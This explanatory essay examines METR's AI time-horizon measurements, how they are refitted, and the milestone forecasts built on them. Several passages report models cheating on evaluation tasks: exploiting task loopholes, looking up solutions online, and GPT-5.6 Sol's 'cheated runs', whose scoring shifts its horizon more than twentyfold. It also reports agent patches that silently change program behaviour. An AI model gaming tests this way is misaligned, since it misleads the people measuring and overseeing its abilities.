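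FrontierCode directly measures whether 2026 models write mergeable patches. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built it with maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who wrote the tasks and marked faults that would stop a merge as "blockers". A patch with any blocker scores zero, and the others receive a weighted score for quality. In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50, which implies about 87% on the easiest 50. The choice of tasks therefore changes the score far more than switching from passing tests to merging did in METR's study, so comparing 34.3% with METR's 42% cannot show whether agents have improved.

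FrontierCode could support its own trend as long as the benchmark stays the same. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that version 1.1 gives a score of zero to runs in which the model looked up solutions online, and that Cognition's leaderboard already uses version 2.0, which Epoch AI lists separately.

Merge rates from ordinary pull requests are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that projects had merged 71% of agents' pull requests, with rates ranging from 43% for GitHub's Copilot to 83% for OpenAI's Codex. The average is about three times the unadjusted merge rate in METR's study. Developers choose which jobs to give an agent and may discard or repair bad patches before anyone else sees them. Projects also merge easy jobs more often, accepting 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of performance improvements. A rising merge rate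 could therefore mean better agents, easier jobs or more careful users.

Merging isn't proof that a patch works, either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged fixes that agents had written to make software faster. Eight made the software slower for at least one of three workload sizes, and 14 changed what the program did in a way the description didn't mention. Replacing test results with merge decisions therefore removes some false passes but adds others.

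Maintainers' standards can also change over time. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that the number of pull requests maintainers dismissed as low-quality AI output rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Most maintainers gave no reason, and those who did cited anything from failed builds to a feeling that the code looked AI-written. If more maintainers lose patience with AI-written code, merge rates will fall even when the code is no worse.

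To extend METR's merge line to 2026 models, the maintainers would therefore have to review the new models' patches alongside older models' patches and a fresh sample of human ones, without knowing which were which. Suppose they now accepted 50% of human patches, down from 68%. A model with an unadjusted merge rate of 30% would then have an adjusted rate of 60%, compared with 44% under the old baseline, and a chart of unadjusted rates would not show that improvement.

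## Refitting the time-horizon curve and its doubling time

After an audit changes some scores, the reviser has to re-estimate each affected model's time horizon and fit a new trend line. METR publishes its code and data, so outsiders can do this too. METR's work in 2026 shows that some choices made in refitting can change the best model's horizon by a third or more, even when every pass and failure stays the same.

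### From rescored runs to a new line

The reviser starts with S, the model's success rate on each task. METR's suite of early 2026 has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. METR gives each task in a family of n a weight, w, of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR found that dropping these weights changed horizons by less than 10%.

A program then finds the h and β that make the log-likelihood as large as possible:

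Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the curve's predicted success rate for a task, and the sum runs over all tasks. Confident wrong predictions lower the sum the most. Before weighting, a task that the agent always fails adds −0.7 to the sum if the curve predicts 50% success, and −6.9 if it predicts 99.9%. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore make the whole curve shallower.

The fit gives the 50% horizon, h, directly. The 80% horizon also depends on β:

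80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. A correction can move the two horizons in opposite directions. Counting every run on very short tasks as a pass lowered the model's 50% horizon but nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to over two hours.

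METR calculates its error bars with a method called the bootstrap. It draws task families at random, with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family and runs within each chosen task, and fits the curve to the resulting sample. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the estimates as the interval. Drawing whole families accounts for the chance that the suite contains an unusual one.

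The last step is to identify the frontier models and fit a straight line to the logarithms of their horizons. METR fits each model separately, so rescoring one model doesn't change the other models' horizons, although it may change which models were at the frontier. Removing a task or changing its length can change every model's horizon.

### Why a few long tasks matter so much

A hypothetical agent passes four of five one-hour tasks and some of five 16-hour tasks. The table gives its 50% time horizon on two suites. The first suite has no tasks longer than 16 hours. The second adds five 256-hour tasks, and the agent fails all of them.

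| Passes on the five 16-hour tasks | Horizon without longer tasks | Horizon with longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 hours | 3.9 hours |
| 2 | 8.5 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 3 | 50 hours | 12 hours |
| 4 | none, because the curve is flat | 21 hours |

Going from two passes to three multiplies the horizon by six in the first suite and by 1.8 in the second. The failures on 256-hour tasks keep the fitted curve from flattening out, because they are evidence that success eventually falls as tasks get longer. Without them, changing one score among the longest tasks can move the horizon more than correcting dozens of scores on shorter ones.

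Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% when METR removed the public tasks, which were 34 of the suite's 228. The model had clearly beaten Claude Opus 4.5 on only five of those 34. Four were RE-Bench problems, on which its success rates were 86% to 100%, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. The fifth was a symbolic regression task, which it passed 83% of the time and Opus 4.5 never passed. Removing the public tasks changed most other models' results much less because those models had more tasks above their horizons.

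METR added its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, when it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on the chart. A reviser can still use a model whose horizon is known only to exceed 16 hours by entering it in the fit as a lower bound. If the line predicts 24 hours for that release date, the bound has little effect, whereas plotting the model at exactly 16 hours would wrongly pull the line down.

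The chart also leaves out some models. In May it had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and METR warned readers not to treat it as a complete record of the most capable models. METR has limited capacity and publishes only estimates it is confident in. If the strongest models are the hardest to estimate, and so are left out most often, a line fitted to the published horizons will be too flat.

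### What changed with Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026 METR replaced its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Some of the removed and updated tasks had loopholes that made cheating easy. METR also changed the software it uses to run the tests.

Adding more long tasks narrowed the uncertainty interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon, lowering its upper limit from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. The central estimate rose only from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. But the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, which makes doublings about 26% more frequent.

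METR did not use exactly the same models for both lines, but this difference did not cause the change in doubling time. Fitting a line to the seven models for which METR lists both an old and a new horizon gives a doubling time of about 174 days with the old suite and 138 days with the new one, almost the same proportional fall as between METR's two lines.

Nearly three-quarters of that change comes from the two oldest of the seven models, both 2023 versions of GPT-4. One's horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 and the other's from 8.5 to 3.6. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, but this affects the slope less because most of the other models are from the same year as GPT-5. Progress since 2023 looks faster mainly because the new suite lowered the estimates for the earliest models.

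That starting point is uncertain. Fithian's analysis found that 2- to 30-minute tasks are all about equally hard for AI models, so a small difference in ability or in the choice of tasks can move a model's horizon a long way within that range. Both GPT-4 versions had horizons in that range under either suite. Dropping them would avoid the problem but leave a trend line that covers only nine months.

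The new test software also contributed to the revision. It cut GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with the old software. The difference was small on the new tasks, and METR attributes most of the revision to the tasks and to random variation between runs. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two trend lines measure slightly different things.

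The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, but METR kept the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 without rerunning those models on the new suite. If the new suite had lowered their horizons as it lowered GPT-4's, the long-run line would also have become steeper.

The post *METR Time Horizons* treated the faster estimates as the main news in the update. It noted that METR's first hint of a speed-up in 2024 rested on only six data points, and it put current growth at tenfold a year. Time Horizon 1.1 supports the speed-up but doesn't independently confirm it, because 155 of its 228 tasks come from the old suite, some in updated form, and it tests many of the same models.

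The starting date also affects the doubling time more than the change of suite does. With Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, or growth of about 7 and 17 times a year, respectively. METR's interval for the 131-day figure is 107 to 161 days. A reviser who reports a new doubling time should keep the old starting date, or a change of dates may look like an effect of the audit.

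### How the regularisation mistake bent the line

The penalty that METR removed in March 2026 came from a standard statistical tool. Its program had been maximising

C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10. The second term rewards a small β, so every curve came out slightly too shallow. METR has since set C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

A shallower curve lengthens a strong agent's horizon and shortens a weak agent's, because most of the strong agent's tasks are shorter than its 50% point and most of the weak agent's are longer. If a strong agent passes 80% of its one-hour tasks and the fitted curve goes through that point, a β of 0.7 gives a 50% horizon of 7.2 hours. If the penalty reduces β to 0.65, the horizon rises to 8.4 hours. For a weak agent that passes 20% of one-hour tasks, the same change in β shortens the horizon from 8.3 minutes to 7.1.

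Removing the penalty therefore lengthens the doubling time. METR calculated its 131-day doubling time before it found the mistake. If the correction grew evenly from zero for GPT-4 in March 2023 to the full 20% cut for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the doubling time would be about 137 days. That change is much smaller than the one that resulted when METR changed its tasks about a month earlier. The 80% horizons of older models moved more than their 50% horizons, so forecasts based on the 80% line need a separate refit.

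METR found that a penalty on steepness improved predictions when it pulled each model's β towards the average for all models instead of towards zero. To test this, METR left out one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest and predicted the model's results on the missing family. Predictions improved as the penalty got stronger, and giving every model the same β produced the lowest error on both of METR's measures. This suggests that estimating a separate steepness for each model mostly adds noise.

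### How far other choices move the newest horizon

METR then tested other reasonable analysis methods. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon changed the most because it was the best model at the time and the closest to the top of the suite. The table includes some combined changes.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
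| Same β for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjustment for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Same β and noise adjustment | 7 hours 51 minutes |
| Private tasks and noise adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| All three changes together | 5 hours 36 minutes |

The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. METR tried curves that allow for this, including one that never predicts more than 99.5% success, and methods that assume no formula, such as averaging the success rate over tasks of similar length. For recent models, the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Several of them predicted results on task families left out of the fit about as well as the standard curve did, so the data give little reason to choose one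 over another.

Errors in the task lengths are harder to deal with. METR estimates that about 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and researchers' guesses are less accurate. To adjust for this noise, METR made 200 altered copies of the data at each level of added noise, fitted the curve to each copy, and extrapolated the results back to zero noise.

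The extrapolation is sensitive to noise. Adding as much noise as METR thinks the data already contain raised Opus 4.6's horizon by between 0 and 150%. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this noise could lower the horizon by 25 to 40%. Noise has the opposite effect on the 80% horizon, lowering it. If a task recorded as taking ten minutes really takes an hour, a model may fail it where the curve predicts success.

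The corrections overlap, so a reviser can't simply multiply their effects. Multiplying the separate reductions from a single β, private tasks and the noise adjustment would take the horizon from 12 hours to 3.2 hours, but making all three changes in one analysis gives 5.6 hours. With a single β, the noise adjustment removes only 6% of the horizon instead of 36%, presumably because both changes correct the same overly shallow curve.

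Even the lowest figure in the table is just inside the published 95% interval, which begins at 5.3 hours. METR is somewhat reassured by this and regards the choice of tasks, which the interval covers, as a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. But the alternatives mostly lower the estimate, while the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it, to 66 hours. A horizon below 12 hours for Opus 4.6 therefore probably deserves more weight than the shape of the interval suggests.

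Older models' horizons changed much less, so these corrections affect the slope, but only a little. In the earlier example of ten models released three months apart, cutting only the newest horizon from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes lengthens a four-month doubling time to 4.4 months.

An outside analysis supports this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human times and carried their uncertainty through to the trend. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's speeds would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

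One of these changes partly offsets METR's reductions. METR averages only the successful human attempts and leaves out people who gave up or ran out of time. Counting the failed attempts increases the estimated task lengths and raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the recorded lengths of the harder tasks would be too short relative to those of the easier ones, and progress would be faster than the trend line shows.

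### Objections to the graph

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely people share the chart as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. It also quotes Google DeepMind engineer Zhengdong Wang, who called the chart "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Critics have asked whether the data can support such claims.

The post *How to game the METR plot* points out that few tasks were in the range that mattered most in 2025. Only six tasks take people two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed none of them. The post suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training the model in a skill that attackers could use. Most of the suite's tasks between one minute and 16 hours come from HCAST, a collection whose published documentation describes each task. A developer could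 therefore lengthen a model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests.

An audit of individual runs would not catch this, because a model trained on such contests would solve them honestly and its passes would be correct. But it would be a mistake to read the longer horizon as progress in software work generally. METR accepts the underlying point, saying that the mix of tasks often leaves a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in both directions. Time Horizon 1.1 was a partial remedy, and GPT-5's 55% rise shows how much a different set of tasks could change one model's result. Breaking down a model's gains by subject would show whether one kind of task is responsible.

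Another objection is that the formula builds in exponential growth. The curve sets the log-odds of success equal to β(log h − log t). If the log-odds on every task rise by the same amount each year and β stays fixed, log h also rises by a constant amount each year, so the horizon h grows exponentially. If the curve measured difficulty in hours instead of the logarithm of hours, the same results could look like linear growth.

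The formula doesn't determine whether the log-odds rise steadily, though. If they had levelled off, the line would have too. METR replies that for models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fits the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. That is a fair answer to the claim that growth is linear, but it has less force against the claim that growth is speeding up, because the test ended just as the fastest growth began and a later comparison of four trend shapes found no clear winner.

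The conversion from human time to difficulty is more doubtful. Fithian estimated it from the data and got horizons that predicted results better than METR's. The chart exaggerates the progress of 2023 and 2024 models, which were moving through the 2-to-30-minute range. But the fast growth of 2025 happened above that range. In Time Horizon 1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had a horizon of 320 minutes. That is one doubling every 113 days, in a range where Fithian found METR's assumption close to correct.

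More recently, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for how long a task their models could complete at 80% success in the companies' own work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap of that size would amount to about five doublings, or roughly a year and a half at recent rates. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation did.

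Naam inferred those 80% horizons from the ECI, Epoch AI's index of general capability, rather than from METR measurements, so errors in the conversion contribute to the gap. METR also says its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work, so its chart does not imply one horizon for all work. The gap's growth is a more serious problem for forecasters than its size, but the evidence for that growth is only four months of data from one company.

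### The line in November 2026

By autumn 2026 the suite had become too easy for the best models. METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, introduced TH2, a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

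The new doubling time is about 110 days, which means the time horizon grows roughly tenfold each year. It falls between the two Time Horizon 1.1 figures of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, took up a large share of spending on computing. The new doubling time shows no sign of a slowdown yet.

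TH2 deals with the lack of long tasks, but it relies even more on guesses about their length. Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon doubles 3.3 times in a year. If the estimates were right for the tasks at the start of that year but double the true length for those at the end, one of those doublings would come from the estimation error, and the real doubling time would be 5.1 months. If the estimates for the later tasks were instead half the true length, the real doubling time would be 2.8 months. Timing skilled people on even a few week-long tasks would help narrow that range.

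A reviser also shouldn't attach TH2 horizons to the end of a Time Horizon 1.1 line. The change from the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1 shifted individual models' horizons by between −57% and +55%, and a similar shift between 1.1 and TH2 would look like a sudden change in progress. The safest approach is to run several older models on the new suite and refit the whole line, scoring cheated runs by the same rule throughout, since the choice of rule alone changed GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon by a factor of more than 20.

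The longer horizons also depend on tasks with a clear right answer. METR gave models some open-ended work too, including designing AI evaluations that its researchers might use. Staff judged none of the results good enough to use, but Claude Opus 5.5 did reach "borderline above the bar", while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are too few of these tasks to fit a trend, so the 3.6-month figure is weak evidence of how fast such judgment is improving.

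## Recalculating milestone dates and reporting the revision

After correcting a horizon, a reviser calculates how many months the correction adds to a milestone date. If every model's horizon was overstated by the same factor, the delay is the doubling time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that factor. The same calculation works for a forecast that starts from one model's horizon instead of the fitted line.

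### Four corrections in months

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, and removing the penalty on steep curves lowered it to 12 hours. The private-task result comes from METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), and the figures for mergeable code from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The last row compares the highest and lowest of the three horizons METR reported for GPT-5.6 Sol.

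| Change in the horizon | Doublings | Months at 7 months per doubling | Months at 131 days | Months at 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, fitting mistake: 14.5 to 12 hours | 0.27 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Opus 4.6, private tasks only: 12 to 7.2 hours | 0.74 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, mergeable work: 50 to 8 minutes | 2.6 | 18.5 | 11.4 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated runs passed or failed: over 270 or 11.3 hours | at least 4.6 | at least 32 | at least 20 | at least 16 |

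At 131 days per doubling, the fitting mistake was worth about 36 days and the private-task result about 97.

The 97-day delay applies to a forecast that starts from Opus 4.6. The public tasks mattered much less for most other models, so a line fitted to all the models moves less. With ten models released three months apart, lowering only the last model's estimate to 7.2 hours delays a 167-hour milestone by about 66 days. The delay grows to about 95 days for a 2,000-hour milestone because the line also becomes slightly flatter.

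The mergeable-work row applies the 131-day doubling time from METR's own tasks to horizons of 50 and 8 minutes from SWE-bench Verified. The time agents need to close the gap depends on how fast the maintainers' horizon grows, which METR's data barely constrain. At the 14-month doubling time fitted earlier to the maintainers' horizons, closing the gap would take about three years instead of 11 months.

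A level error shifts milestone dates less when progress is faster, because models regain the lost doublings sooner. Each correction in the table shifts dates about half as much at 3.6 months per doubling as at seven. This reduction depends on the error staying the same size. Going by the reported figures, counting cheated runs as passes rather than failures made a difference of about five months for GPT-5.4 and at least 20 months for GPT-5.6 Sol.

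### Uncertainties larger than the corrections

A forecaster also has to choose which years of data to fit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three starting years. The last column uses the new suite's doubling times to count forward from Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026 and has a 12-hour horizon.

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | 167-hour horizon reached |
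|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | January 2027 |

Changing the starting year moves the milestone by 13 months, about four times as much as the private-task correction. The fitting mistake made little difference to these rates. Poleg's *Old/New* charts a later METR results file, with doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. That file covers models up to April 2026, so newer models may have offset some of the effect of the fix.

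Growth may also be faster than exponential. Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 131 days. The doubling times then add up to about three and a half years, by which point the horizon would have passed every finite length. A 2,000-hour horizon would arrive 23 months after Opus 4.6, compared with 32 months if the doubling time stayed constant. If every model's horizon were overstated by a factor of two, correcting the error would delay that milestone by only two months, compared with 4.3 months under a constant doubling time.

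METR says there is little data on how much growth will speed up, and that in the AI Futures Project's model this parameter alone can move the arrival of an Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050. An Automated Coder is an AI system that a leading AI company would keep using for coding even if that meant losing all its human software engineers. The corrections in the first table all shift dates by much less than 22 years.

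The milestone date also depends on the success rate chosen. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon, so at 131 days per doubling, the 80% horizon would reach the same length more than 14 months later. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a much larger gap for software work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. It forecasts 50% horizons of years to decades on such tasks by the end of 2026, but 90% horizons of only hours or days. Going from a working day to a working year takes eight doublings, or almost three years at the same rate.

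In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened its assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, partly because of METR's new suite, and cut the 80% horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years of work to one. Assuming a constant doubling time from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes, the two changes bring the Automated Coder date forward by about 22 months. About seven of those months come from the lower requirement, which no audit could confirm or refute.

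A long horizon may not be the right milestone. Cotra argues that people can usually divide a project of several months into shorter tasks. If that were fully true, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make continuous progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that dividing projects this way will fully work, because workers who understand the whole project do better than those who see only their own piece. But if it works for many software projects, a forecast based on a one-year horizon will be several doublings too late.

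A changed definition can also move the horizon enormously without moving the milestone date much. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon as the task length at which the model's success curve crosses that of METR's human testers. According to the paper, the horizon drops from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks. The drop is so large because the two curves are nearly parallel, so a small shift in one moves the crossing point a long way. The usual formula would turn this difference of more than 33 doublings into a 12-year delay, but the estimated date of human-level performance moves only from early to late 2026. The formula fails here because a horizon defined this way doesn't double at a steady rate.

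### Whether a correction would have rescued Cotra's forecast

In January, Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. In March, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours. METR had fixed its fitting mistake two days earlier, so the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 that prompted the change already included the correction.

The table extends three versions of that horizon to 31 December, almost 11 months after the model's release.

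| Opus 4.6's horizon in February | Year-end horizon at 196 days per doubling | At 131 days | At 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, standard fit | 38 hours | 69 hours | 157 hours |
| 7.2 hours, private tasks only | 23 hours | 41 hours | 94 hours |
| 5.3 hours, private tasks and noise adjustment | 17 hours | 30 hours | 70 hours |

The corrections bring the year-end horizon down to Cotra's January median only if growth also falls back to its long-run rate. At that rate, the estimate from private tasks alone is 23 hours, almost exactly what Cotra predicted. If growth continues at the rate since 2023, even the most severe correction in the table leaves the horizon above 24 hours, though within Cotra's original range.

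Cotra also had evidence that didn't depend on the fitted curve. The suite had 19 software-engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, very precisely specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Correcting the horizon from 12 hours to seven would not have changed those results, although the 14 successes would be less impressive if the tasks were shorter than estimated.

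By November, METR estimated on its new suite that models such as GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, or about 2.7 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The March guess of over 100 hours was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. Cotra's revision was in the right direction but seems to have been too large, although METR changed the tasks in between, and newer models may have longer horizons.

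The result could also depend on the scoring rule. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was well short of 24 hours when METR counted its cheated runs as failures and well past 24 hours when METR discarded them. A forecast about a reported horizon should name the task suite and the rule for cheated runs in advance.

### AI 2027's missed SWE-bench score

AI 2027 forecast that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives a starting score of 72% and a best actual score of 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1, and calls progress surprisingly slow. *Checking in on AI-2027* gives higher scores, 80% for Opus 4.1 in August and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, and treats the forecast as a near miss. These scores are probably higher because the models could make several attempts and choose the best one.

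If no model could pass any of the roughly 82 tasks that OpenAI later found to be flawed, the highest possible score was 83.6%, so the 85% forecast could not have come true. A separate survey of forecasters predicted 88% by the end of 2025, which was also above that limit. The actual score was 81%.

Counting only the other 418 tasks doesn't test the forecast fairly either, because it raises the starting score from 72% to 86%, which is already above the forecast 85%. Comparing agents' actual improvement with the improvement forecast in the scenario is more useful. The forecast rise from 72% to 85% is a gain of 0.79 in log-odds.

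| Score used for mid-2025 | Reported gain in log-odds | Gain on 418 valid tasks | Forecast gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74.5% | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 1.28 | 0.79 |

Before the correction, progress was slower than forecast with either score. After it, progress was still too slow with the lower score but well ahead of the forecast with the higher one. But an 80% score leaves only 18 failures on valid tasks, and the corrected gain would be smaller if the mid-2025 model had passed more of the flawed tasks than the earlier model. Weak tests and leaked answers may also have affected the gain.

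The miss still counts as a forecasting error, because the prediction was about the benchmark's score and anyone could have looked for broken tasks beforehand. It is much weaker evidence about whether agents were improving more slowly than the scenario assumed. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and uses only 484 of its 500 tasks.

In early 2026, the project estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, based partly on the SWE-bench result. In its August update, the project dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the calculation and put the pace at 70 to 90%.

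An error in the forecast can matter as much as an error in the data. The AI Futures Project originally published a graph with a mistake in its predicted time horizons. Measured 80% time horizons were growing at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken line, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the same model. A year of predicted progress takes about 18 months at 0.66 times the predicted pace and less than 12 months at 1.04 times.

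### The AI Futures Project's 2027 forecast

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is the group's term for AI so good at research that a company would choose it over the best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of these forecasters had given only a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029.

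Time horizons played a small part in this change. The group's original model used them to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes "huge weaknesses" in that method. Nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. The August update therefore added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up their software engineers) as measures, and gave uplift the most weight.

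The simple extrapolations in the November update all start from measures other than time horizons, such as AI's skill at choosing experiments, staff reports of uplift and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated. They give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Time horizons can still affect the forecast through the group's full model, which gives a median of February 2027. For that estimate, the model keeps its existing parameter ranges but uses only simulated futures that match the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic.

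That estimate was the largest reason for the new forecast. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Applying the same 80% share, on a logarithmic scale, to METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4. The update uses 1.2 as a possible value for May 2026, so at the low end the speed-up would not have increased since then.

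Rescoring METR's task suite would leave most of this forecast unchanged, but staff reports can be inflated too. The August update includes a simple model in which uplift minus one doubles every five months until uplift reaches 20, the level assumed for an Automated Coder. This model has the same form as the time-horizon formula, so the effect of an overstatement is easy to calculate.

| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Source of the figure | Months until uplift reaches 20 |
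|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study of developers | 44 |
| 2 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 |

The first and last rows are 31 months apart, which is more than the 20-month difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's highest and lowest scorings. METR thinks its study understated uplift, while the staff probably overstated it, so the true value is probably between the two. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* argues that a steady bias among staff would not change the growth rate. As with time horizons, that holds only if the inflation in (uplift − 1) stays constant over time.

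In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. Many people with longer timelines expect the delay to come later, for example when AI systems need data from fields outside AI research, and METR's estimate provides no evidence about that step. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably drove some of the acceleration. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

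The objection about later steps applies more to the 35 to 65% forecast than to the one about AI research. Neither forecast depends much on the time-horizon line, so an audit that supports the line would not confirm them.

### What to publish with a revised trend

Other forecasters can use a revision only if they can tell which numbers changed and why. METR's results page makes much of this clear. METR labels its two series Time Horizon 1.0 and 1.1, links to its data and code, and keeps a dated list of updates. The list shows that METR added Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, corrected the fitting mistake on 3 March and added its 16-hour warning on 8 May.

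METR kept the label 1.1 when it corrected the mistake. Opus 4.6 therefore has two published Time Horizon 1.1 results, and anyone quoting one also has to give its date. The log entry omits the size of the change, which METR explained in a separate post 17 days later. A new version number for every change to existing results would prevent this confusion, especially if the log also listed each model's old and new horizon.

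When METR changed its task suite, it listed old and new time horizons side by side for seven models and left the new column blank for five that it had not rerun. Its long-run chart also marks the three early models whose old horizons it carried over. Readers can refit both series using only the models that appear in both, which separates the effect of new tasks from the effect of a different selection of models.

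The reviser should also publish an error bar for the change itself. METR notes that the new doubling time lies within the old one's interval, but that interval shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new task set. Most of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 came from the old suite, so the two estimates should agree more closely than the interval suggests. Resampling the shared tasks together, refitting both lines each time and recording the difference in doubling time would give a more suitable interval.

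The same scoring rule and cheating checks should apply to every model on the trend line. Where that is impossible, the chart should mark the exceptions. METR, for example, used its old software to run two older models on the new tasks before the models went out of service, and disclosed this in a footnote. Publishing each run's original result and the reviewers' decision on cheating would let outsiders rescore all the models under a different cheating rule.

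When the choice of rule changes the milestone date, a report should give the date under each rule. METR reported GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon under each rule for scoring cheated runs. If horizons double every 131 days from that June evaluation, they will reach the 167-hour milestone in November 2027 if cheated runs count as failures, and in December 2026 if METR discards them. If cheated runs count as passes, the model had already reached the milestone when METR evaluated it.

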